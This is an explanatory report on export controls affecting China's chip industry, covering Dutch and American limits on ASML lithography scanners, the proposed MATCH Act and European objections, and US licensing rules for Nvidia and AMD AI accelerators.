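The Netherlands ended this arrangement in September 2024 by adding the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its own export control list. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country controls the scanner, so ASML would now apply for licenses from the Dutch government instead of the American one, as ASML (2024) explained. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave a different reason for the change: "I'm making this decision for our safety" (The Star, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, 2024). China's Commerce Ministry attributed the change to American coercion (Bits&Chips, *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*).

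The reasons are compatible, because the Netherlands regained the decision by controlling the scanners at least as widely as the United States did. The Dutch rule is broader, since ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell these two models to any Chinese fab, while the American rule covered only advanced fabs. The Dutch government can still approve sales that Washington would have refused, but it would then be openly responsible for them.

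A further Dutch measure took effect on 1 April 2025, covering certain measuring and inspection equipment but no additional scanners. ASML makes some equipment of this kind but said it expected no further effect on its business.

### The American package of December 2024

BIS issued its two direct product rules for machines on 2 December 2024 because Chinese companies had kept buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. One rule applies to the most advanced machines sent to any buyer in China, and the other to a wider range of machines sent to Footnote 5 companies. On the same day BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 entries, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

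The new rules would have put almost all of ASML's advanced sales to China under American control, but BIS exempted 33 countries. The list includes the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. BIS said it exempted the 33 because their governments belong to international control arrangements and can themselves restrict the important machines. The rule for the most advanced machines also exempts any other country that adopts equivalent controls.

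The exemption left the decision with allied governments, but it also gave Washington a strong threat. BIS has already claimed jurisdiction over the machines, and would only have to remove the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries to use that jurisdiction against ASML. The Dutch government therefore has a reason to keep its controls close to the American ones even when Washington makes no new demand.

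Because of the exemption, American suppliers may lose orders to foreign companies that need no American licence. BIS partly allowed for this by normally considering a Footnote 5 company's application to buy a machine on its merits if a comparable foreign machine is available without an American licence. The exception is when the company's entry on the list sets a stricter policy.

BIS also moved scanners like the NXT:1980i to a separate category for machines that can make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. The United States controls sales of these machines to Footnote 5 companies and advanced fabs, but not to every buyer in China.

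The American controls on machines have changed little since. TIMEWELL found the exemption for Japan still in place in October 2026. A BIS rule of 19 November dealt mainly with AI chips and remote access to them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The MATCH Act, which would extend the controls to all immersion scanners, was still before Congress on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

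### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The Entity List traditionally covered only the organisations it named. If a listed chipmaker set up a subsidiary as a separate company, an American supplier could often sell to the subsidiary without a licence. The chipmaker could then obtain restricted goods through the subsidiary, and by the time BIS listed that subsidiary, the chipmaker could have set up another.

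On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least half. If one listed company holds 30% of a fab and another holds 20%, the rule covers the fab. The rule also applies to indirect ownership, so it covers a fab that is 50% owned by a holding company if a listed company owns 60% of that holding company. Exporters who know that a listed company has a stake, but not how large it is, must determine its size or apply for a licence.

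The affiliates rule applied to companies outside China. It brought Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products, under the same restrictions as its Chinese owner, Wingtech, which BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024.

China objected strongly and announced broad new controls on rare earths in October 2025. At the end of that month the two governments agreed to a truce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. Shortly before the year was up, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

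BIS has not withdrawn the affiliates rule, so it will return in January unless BIS acts. Until then, an American toolmaker can sell some equipment without a licence to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese group. If the subsidiary makes advanced chips, the toolmaker needs a licence anyway because of how the equipment will be used. The rule therefore matters most for fabs that make, or say they make, older chips.

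It would change less for ASML, since most of its scanners ship from the Netherlands. It would mainly affect parts from ASML's American plants and machines shipped from countries without an exemption.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Some of the most advanced fabs in China belong to foreign companies. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. The October 2022 rules also applied to these fabs, which would gradually have stopped working without permission to import American machines and parts.

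BIS first gave the three companies permission for a year. It then made them "validated end users", approving their fabs in advance so that suppliers could ship specified goods without a separate licence each time. Samsung and SK Hynix received this status in October 2023, with no end date.

In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the status from the Korean fabs at the end of the year, and it soon did the same for TSMC. The administration argued that the arrangement gave foreign companies an advantage over American ones, which had to apply for licences. BIS said it would license what the fabs needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. It then approved annual licences for 2026 for all three companies. An annual licence gives BIS more control, because each year it can review what the fabs have bought and change the terms. It also makes planning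 harder for the companies, because a machine can take more than a year to arrive.

A chipmaker with American permission to bring a Dutch scanner into China may still need a Dutch licence. The Dutch controls depend on the model and the destination, so even Samsung needs a licence from the Dutch government to bring an NXT:1980i to Xi'an. Foreign companies with fabs in China cannot bring in EUV machines either. In 2021 SK Hynix's plan to use EUV in Wuxi ran into American objections, and the company has kept its EUV production in South Korea.

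### What ASML may still supply in December 2026

| Machines | Sales to fabs in China |
|---|---|
| EUV and High-NA EUV | None. The Hague has never let ASML ship one to a Chinese customer |
| Immersion: NXT:2000i and later | Only with a Dutch licence, which ASML does not expect to receive |
| Immersion: NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Only with a Dutch licence. Advanced fabs are unlikely to get one |
| Older immersion models with an overlay above 2.40 nm | No licence in most cases |
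| Dry DUV | No licence in most cases |

ASML's expectations come from January 2024, when it told investors that it did not expect to get licences for the NXT:2000i and later models in China, or for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i at a handful of advanced fabs there. The last two rows are marked "in most cases" because the Dutch government can still stop a sale with a military purpose, and American law can still apply depending on a machine's content, its buyer or the place it ships from.

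ASML may also service machines that it legally sold to China, but the work it can do depends on the fab and where the parts come from. Its engineers can do ordinary maintenance with parts that aren't on any control list. They need a Dutch licence for anything on the Dutch list, which can include software and technical know-how as well as equipment. If a part comes from the United States and the fab makes advanced chips, ASML also needs an American licence, which BIS will normally refuse if the fab is Chinese-owned.

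Upgrades are more restricted than repairs, because an upgrade can turn an older scanner into something close to a controlled one. In December 2024 BIS added equipment, software and know-how for making immersion scanners more productive to its control list. It also clarified that a software key needs the same licence as the product it unlocks. A fab added to the Entity List can therefore lose access to American software it already uses when the key comes up for renewal. BIS also warned suppliers to be suspicious of requests to service a machine that another party has modified for more advanced work.

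Neither ASML nor the Dutch government publishes individual licences, so outsiders cannot tell which advanced Chinese fabs still receive full service. Scanners need regular maintenance to keep their overlay accurate. A fab that kept its machines but lost ASML's engineers and parts could probably run for some time, though with falling yields and more frequent breakdowns. Multi-patterned layers would be affected first.

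## What does the MATCH Act demand of US allies, and why does Europe object?

The MATCH Act, a US bill, would give allies a deadline to stop supplying certain chipmaking machines to China. If an ally missed the deadline, the US government would have to impose the ban on that ally's companies itself. On 8 December 2026 a softened version appeared in the annual defence bill, which the House of Representatives could vote on that week. The Netherlands and the European Commission object mainly because Washington would decide what European companies may sell.

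### What the original bill would ban

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), contains two bans, one defined by the machine and the other by the buyer. Both are licence requirements with a "policy of denial", meaning officials would normally refuse applications.

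The ban on machines applies to all of China, and to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It covers every immersion DUV scanner, regardless of overlay, and tools for cryogenic etching, for cobalt deposition and for making the vertical connections in stacked chips such as HBM. It also covers everything that already needs an American licence for any destination in China. US agencies would add any other machine or component that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. That test could extend the ban to ASML's dry DUV scanners, since China makes few comparable machines.

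The second ban covers almost any item sent to a "covered facility". Chinese fabs that make advanced chips fall into this group. So does any plant that belongs, or has ever belonged, to one of these companies:

- SMIC, Huawei or Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry
- the memory makers CXMT and YMTC
- any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment

The definition extends to these companies' affiliates and joint-venture partners, and to companies that have a joint research agreement with them. This part has no geographical limit, so read literally, it could cover a fab in Europe whose owner was developing a manufacturing process with Hua Hong.

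The bill would ban servicing as well as sales at covered facilities. It defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice. The original bill would therefore end the ordinary maintenance that ASML can still do at advanced Chinese fabs.

Foreign-owned fabs in China are exempt if they exist when the bill becomes law and a company based outside China continues to own and run them. This protects the existing Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants, but not any new fab they might build in China.

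| Transaction | Rules in force in December 2026 | Original bill |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i for a Chinese fab making 40 nm car chips | Dutch licence, which The Hague may grant | Ban |
| Older immersion scanner with an overlay above 2.40 nm | No licence in most cases | Ban |
| Dry DUV scanner for an independent fab making older chips | No licence in most cases | Ban only if US agencies add such machines to the list |
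| Dry DUV scanner for SMIC | No licence in most cases | Ban |
| Routine repair at an advanced Chinese-owned fab | Legal with uncontrolled parts from outside the United States | Ban |
| NXT:1980i for Samsung's fab in Xi'an | Dutch licence | No new ban, but ASML still needs the Dutch licence |

### The deadline for allies

The bill gives the head of BIS and the Secretary of State 60 days to list the covered machines and facilities. They must start negotiating with allies at once. After 150 days, they must certify to Congress that every allied country that makes such machines has adopted both bans, or name the countries that have not.

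They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed and at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. If a law with these terms took effect on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or until 28 August with the extension. That is tight even for a willing government, because the Dutch controls of 2023 took about seven months to go from political agreement in January to taking effect.

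If a country missed the deadline, the US government would have to write its own rules. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, as it already does under the foreign direct product rule, forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China, or do both. BIS could already do the first by ending the Dutch exemption. The bill would require action by a set date and leave the president's officials little room to offer concessions on the controls in talks with Beijing.

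Washington could lift its controls for a country that later adopted equivalent ones. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

### How Congress narrowed the bill

Senators introduced their own version in April. It names five Chinese companies, all chipmakers, while the House bill's opening statement names 15, including ten toolmakers. Both versions gave allies 150 days.

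Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the House bill's sponsors soon removed several restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies. Their removal of the ban on cryogenic etching tools left immersion DUV as the only technology under a countrywide ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking*, a summary of the Reuters story, reports that the new draft kept the licence requirement for servicing covered facilities. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by 36 votes to 8.

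The amendment made the bill less costly for American companies. Lam Research is one of the main suppliers of cryogenic etching tools, but no American company makes immersion scanners. Japan's Tokyo Electron, which also makes etching tools, benefited as well. The countrywide ban then fell almost entirely on ASML and, to a much smaller extent, on Nikon.

### The defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures that might not pass on their own. In July, senators planned to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

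This year's defence bill was unusually hard to pass. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House approved its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason.

In early December Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might not make it into the final defence bill. He wanted it amended first, which he thought could delay it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He did not oppose its aim, and expected Congress to keep restricting China's access to chip technology.

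The text released on 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), did include the MATCH Act. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that this version was softer than the original April bill but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that can currently be exported to China. Because McGuire referred to several tools, the ban may reach beyond immersion scanners.

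Whether the servicing ban remains in the act matters at least as much. On 7 December, the day before the text came out, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) still described the act as barring ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers.

The House, the Senate and the president all have to approve the defence bill. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats could block this one as they did in July. If a bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. The MATCH Act has supporters in both parties, so a delay would probably lead to another attempt, perhaps with a text closer to what Gallego wants.

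### The sponsors' case

Supporters argue that American companies already obey stricter rules than their foreign rivals. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which favours the bill, calls this a gap in the export controls that China exploits. The gap is real, because Tokyo Electron can ship tools from Japan to Footnote 5 companies without the American licence that a US supplier would need. But the primer overstates it by describing American toolmakers as barred from selling directly to China, where they still sell a great deal to fabs that make older chips.

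This is a good argument for the ban on covered facilities, which would apply to American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers alike, but a weaker one for the ban on immersion scanners, because no American company is losing scanner orders to ASML.

The argument for that ban is that a scanner bought to make 40 nm car chips could also print layers of a 7 nm chip, though with a larger alignment error if it is an older model. According to the primer, China has imported hundreds of immersion scanners from the Netherlands, and Chinese fabs use such machines with multi-patterning to make advanced chips. The Dutch system relies on the buyer's stated purpose, and Dutch officials have limited means of checking how a Chinese fab uses a scanner years later. A countrywide ban avoids that problem but also cuts off fabs that make only car chips.

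A ban on servicing would be the bill's most powerful measure, because scanners need constant maintenance. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields at Chinese fabs would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. IO+ does not say who made these estimates. If they are roughly right, a ban on sales alone would have little effect on the two memory makers before about 2030, while a ban on servicing would hurt them by 2028.

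Congress also acted because the Trump administration had not updated the controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted that the Biden administration updated them every year from 2022, but nobody had made a substantive change since December 2024. The Trump administration had even considered loosening them. More recently, support for the bill grew because of a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials have linked to Chinese intelligence. China denies the link, and the scandal is unrelated to lithography.

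### The Dutch and European case

The Dutch government had hoped to avoid a confrontation. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. Darroch reports that the government wanted to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington that month to argue against the MATCH Act.

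By November the Dutch government had sharpened its tone, calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*) and called the matter one of national interest (ANP, 2026, *Kabinet over Match Act*).

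EU trade ministers discussed the bill four days later. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and several ministers raised it with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," as quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He offered closer coordination on an equal footing. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reported that the EU shared the American aim but warned against coercive measures.

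Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His claim does not address the sponsors' main complaint, which is about machines and services that European companies supply to China legally.

The lower house of the Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet would send a letter too. He called the bill extraordinarily unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He said Europe had to be able to decide on its own economic future (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen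 ASML* (2026)).

Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to hold talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. His spokeswoman cited the urgency of the issue, according to APA's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026). Before leaving, he said the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect".

These statements contain two objections. The first is about sovereignty and would apply even if the controls were well designed. A Dutch minister is accountable to the Dutch parliament for Dutch export licences, but under the bill would have to refuse them on terms set by the US. The second is practical, as the Dutch government prefers to judge each sale separately and believes that controls work best when countries cooperate voluntarily.

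The practical argument has some support, since negotiation produced the Dutch controls of 2023 and 2024, though only under American pressure. IO+ also reports a concern that the bill would damage trust in the Wassenaar Arrangement. That concern is weaker, because Wassenaar had already failed to control these scanners.

European politicians also complain of a double standard, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced AI chips in China while trying to stop sales of Dutch machines. The defence bill also restricts chip sales, so the complaint would be much weaker if the bill passed.

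Nobody in the Dutch government has publicly named a countermeasure. Sjoerdsma said only that the cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed. Some Dutch politicians want European measures to protect leading companies, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), but the report gives no details.

### What ASML and others could lose

China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Revenue from China would fall less sharply, from about €10.8 billion to about €9 billion, because sales elsewhere have grown quickly.

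IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, which is most of what the company earns in China. In early December, JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%.

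Dassen's figure is hard to explain by servicing alone. Service and upgrades made up about 28% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter, so a servicing ban in China could reduce total revenue by 14% only if half of that service revenue came from China. The estimate probably also includes lost machine sales, since Chinese fabs would likely stop buying machines that ASML could not maintain.

ASML has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea and argues that it would speed up the development of Chinese machines. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it may still be right. Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European companies and could disrupt chip supply worldwide.

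American toolmakers have mixed interests. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned roughly $19 billion in China in 2025. They would benefit if Japanese and Dutch rivals had to stop supplying the same Chinese fabs. But if Congress widened the list of banned machines, they would lose sales, and Chinese customers would have another reason to replace them with local suppliers.

Japan's companies at risk, including Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, are at least as numerous as the Netherlands', but its government does not appear to have protested in public as the Dutch have. Quiet lobbying may have helped Japan, since the amended House bill spared cryogenic etching tools.

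China protested against the Dutch controls of 2023 and could respond to new ones by acting against European companies. Rules it adopted in 2021 also let it forbid companies from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and Chinese customers can sue companies that comply anyway. ASML could therefore face claims in Chinese courts if it stopped servicing SMIC's scanners because of an American law.

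### Could the United States enforce the ban?

ASML would probably obey, as it did in October 2022 when Washington restricted the work of its American employees. It relies on its plants in Connecticut and San Diego, and it sells to Intel and Micron. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, or about €120 million for a €60 million scanner. It can also cut a company off from American goods and technology, which would stop ASML's production of EUV machines. ASML would probably lose more from that than from giving up the fifth of its sales at stake.

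A sale would also be hard to hide, because a scanner fills several lorries and takes a team months to install. Servicing is harder to monitor, since an engineer can give advice over the phone. The larger enforcement risk is that fabs would hire ASML's former Chinese employees or use local repair companies, which have no American business to lose.

The Dutch government or the EU could forbid ASML to follow the American rule, and the company would then break either American or European law whatever it did. Washington would have to decide whether to carry out its threat, which would severely harm American chipmakers. At ASML's planned output for 2026, each month without American parts would hold up five or six ordinary EUV machines. TSMC needs these machines to make chips for Nvidia and AMD, and Intel needs them for its own processors.

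A narrower measure would be more credible. Washington could forbid ASML to put lasers from its San Diego unit into scanners for China, but allow them in every other machine. The Japanese company Gigaphoton makes similar lasers for DUV scanners, so the ban would work best if Japan joined. It would not affect the supply of EUV machines unless the Netherlands retaliated.

If ASML complied, American chipmakers might gain at first. Chipmakers outside China are short of machines, so Intel and Micron could get some of the immersion scanners that would have gone to China. Later they could pay more, because ASML would earn less from China and would need its remaining customers to cover more of its research costs.

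European suppliers would also have a reason to replace American components where they could. Doing so would weaken the US threat to withhold parts, the one part of its jurisdiction claim that the US can enforce without European cooperation. The machines would still be subject to American jurisdiction, because the foreign direct product rule could cover them based on the chips they contain.

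## Which AI chips may American firms sell to China?

American firms need a licence from BIS to sell China most of the accelerators useful in a data centre. Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024. It normally refuses licences for faster chips. Few of the approved chips have reached China. Nvidia's deliveries began only in mid-2026, and in November the company said it had stopped them.

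### How the rules measure a chip

The main American measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An accelerator typically runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length cancels out that gain. Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 gives the same result. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

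A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with fin-shaped or newer transistors count towards the area. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.0.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
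|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 8.7 | 5,300 |

AMD's MI325X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X but faster memory, at 6,000 GB/s. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives it a TPP of 20,800 because it rounds the speed down to 1,300. Manufacturers often advertise speeds twice as high as those in the table by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zero, but the rules don't count this doubling.

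### The first limits, and the chips built around them

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. BIS included the data-rate limit because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results. The A100 scored just above 4,800 and exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s.

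Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 GB/s. It later sold a version of the H100 with similarly slowed links as the H800. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips share less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

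In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed and added performance density. A data-centre chip now came under control if it met any one of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Density matters because a buyer can link several small chips to do the work of a large one. If Nvidia had made a chip a quarter the size of the H100, its TPP would have been about 4,000, below the first limit. Its density would still have been 19.4, far above the limit in the other two tests. Only the first test applies to chips for PCs and games. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was over that limit, with a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China.

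An accelerator could now avoid the controls only if it was slow for its size. Nvidia's H20 has a die as large as the H100's but only 15% of the H100's TPP. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density of 2.9 is just below the 3.2 threshold.

However, the rules still did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100. Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each fills 70 GB. An H20 can read it about 57 times a second (4,000 GB/s / 70 GB) and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could write text faster for a single user. The H100 would still be much faster in training or when serving many users at once, because it could use each reading of the parameters for many calculations.

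AMD took longer to produce a chip for China. According to press reports in March 2024, it had shown American officials a slowed-down accelerator and learned that it still needed a licence. It then sold the MI308, a weaker version of the MI300X, without a licence. AMD has said little about the MI308's speed, but we can roughly estimate its maximum from the export limits. The MI300X has about 2,400 square millimetres of logic dies. If the MI308 has the same area, a density below 1.6 means a TPP below 3,840 (1.6 × 2,400), less than a fifth of the MI300X's.

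### Memory, and a rule for the whole world

In December 2024 BIS also restricted HBM, the stacked memory that accelerators need. The rule controls any stack with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s from about 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS said every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit. South Korean memory makers also need an American licence to send these stacks to China, because the foreign direct product rule applies to them.

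The HBM rule covers loose stacks but not stacks already mounted in an accelerator. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, while Huawei could no longer legally import HBM for its own accelerators.

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have controlled sales of accelerators worldwide. It would have let 18 close allies buy freely and kept the near-total ban on sales to China. Most other countries would each have received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 / 15,832), and larger purchases would have needed special approval. The administration wanted to stop China from getting around the controls through third countries, but the quotas angered governments that the United States considered friends.

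The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It has not written a successor. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that he did not think the rule was "worth replacing", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The administration has instead dealt with some countries individually, and that month it eased accelerator exports to the United Arab Emirates.

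### The H20 and MI308: a ban, then a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration closed the gap in the rules that had allowed H20 sales to China. It told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell China the H20, the MI308 or any chip with similar memory or link speeds. The companies had already made chips for Chinese customers that they could not easily sell elsewhere, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion.

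The ban lasted three months. In July both companies said the US government had assured them that it would grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed that, in exchange for the licences, they would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

The payment was legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. A company that can't sell without a licence has little choice but to pay, even if supporters could call the payment a voluntary contract. The arrangement also weakened the security argument for the controls, since paying the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

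### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China and AMD could sell the MI325X, in return for a 25% charge (JD Supra). The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Trump kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to approve them. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States by 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for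 Chip Exports to China* (2026).

The exporter has to certify several other things:

- Its sales of the model to China, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can have 500,000.
- The sales will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
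- The buyer is not a military user and will screen its own customers, including those who rent the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

A company with more American orders than it can fill would struggle to make the second promise honestly. The first promise limits a chip's sales to China to half its American sales. The H20 and MI308 were made for China and have no American sales, so on a literal reading neither qualifies for the new policy. AMD's licences for the MI308 predate the rule.

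The policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and BIS still normally refuses to let them go directly from there to China, so they have to pass through the United States first. This lets the government collect its money through a tariff. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for those for use in American data centres. On an H200 worth $30,000, the tariff is $7,500. An import tariff is easier to defend in court than a tax on exports, although here it has much the same effect.

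### What the controls have cost AMD

AMD estimated in May 2025 that the MI308 ban would cost it $1.5 billion in sales that year. In the second quarter it recorded a charge of about $800 million for chips it could not sell and for related commitments to suppliers. On revenue of $7.7 billion, the charge cut AMD's adjusted gross margin by about ten percentage points, to 43%. The company made an operating loss of $134 million.

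AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company had licences for some MI308 shipments and was prepared to pay the 15%. In the last quarter of the year, AMD sold $390 million of MI308s in China. These included chips it had already written off, so it reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge. It expected only about $100 million of MI308 sales in the first quarter of 2026.

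Nvidia lost far more in dollars, but AMD was still trying to show that large customers would run their models on its accelerators, and Chinese internet companies were among the few buyers big enough to help. Orders from OpenAI and Meta have since made China much less important to AMD. Its data centre division's quarterly revenue is now more than twenty times what the MI308 brought in during its best quarter in China.

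By September 2026 AMD was trying to sell different products in China. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) describes a turn towards AI PCs, small computers for running AI agents, and "edge" devices, which run models locally instead of in a data centre. AMD is also working with Chinese developers and universities. Most PC chips fall well below the licence limits, so Washington can't stop these sales as easily as it stopped those of the MI308. Students who learn AMD's software might later choose its accelerators, if the rules allow it.

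### Beijing's discouragement

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases as soon as Washington allowed them again. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained a "backdoor" through which an outsider could track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. Officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September, according to press reports, the regulator told large internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s between August and October.

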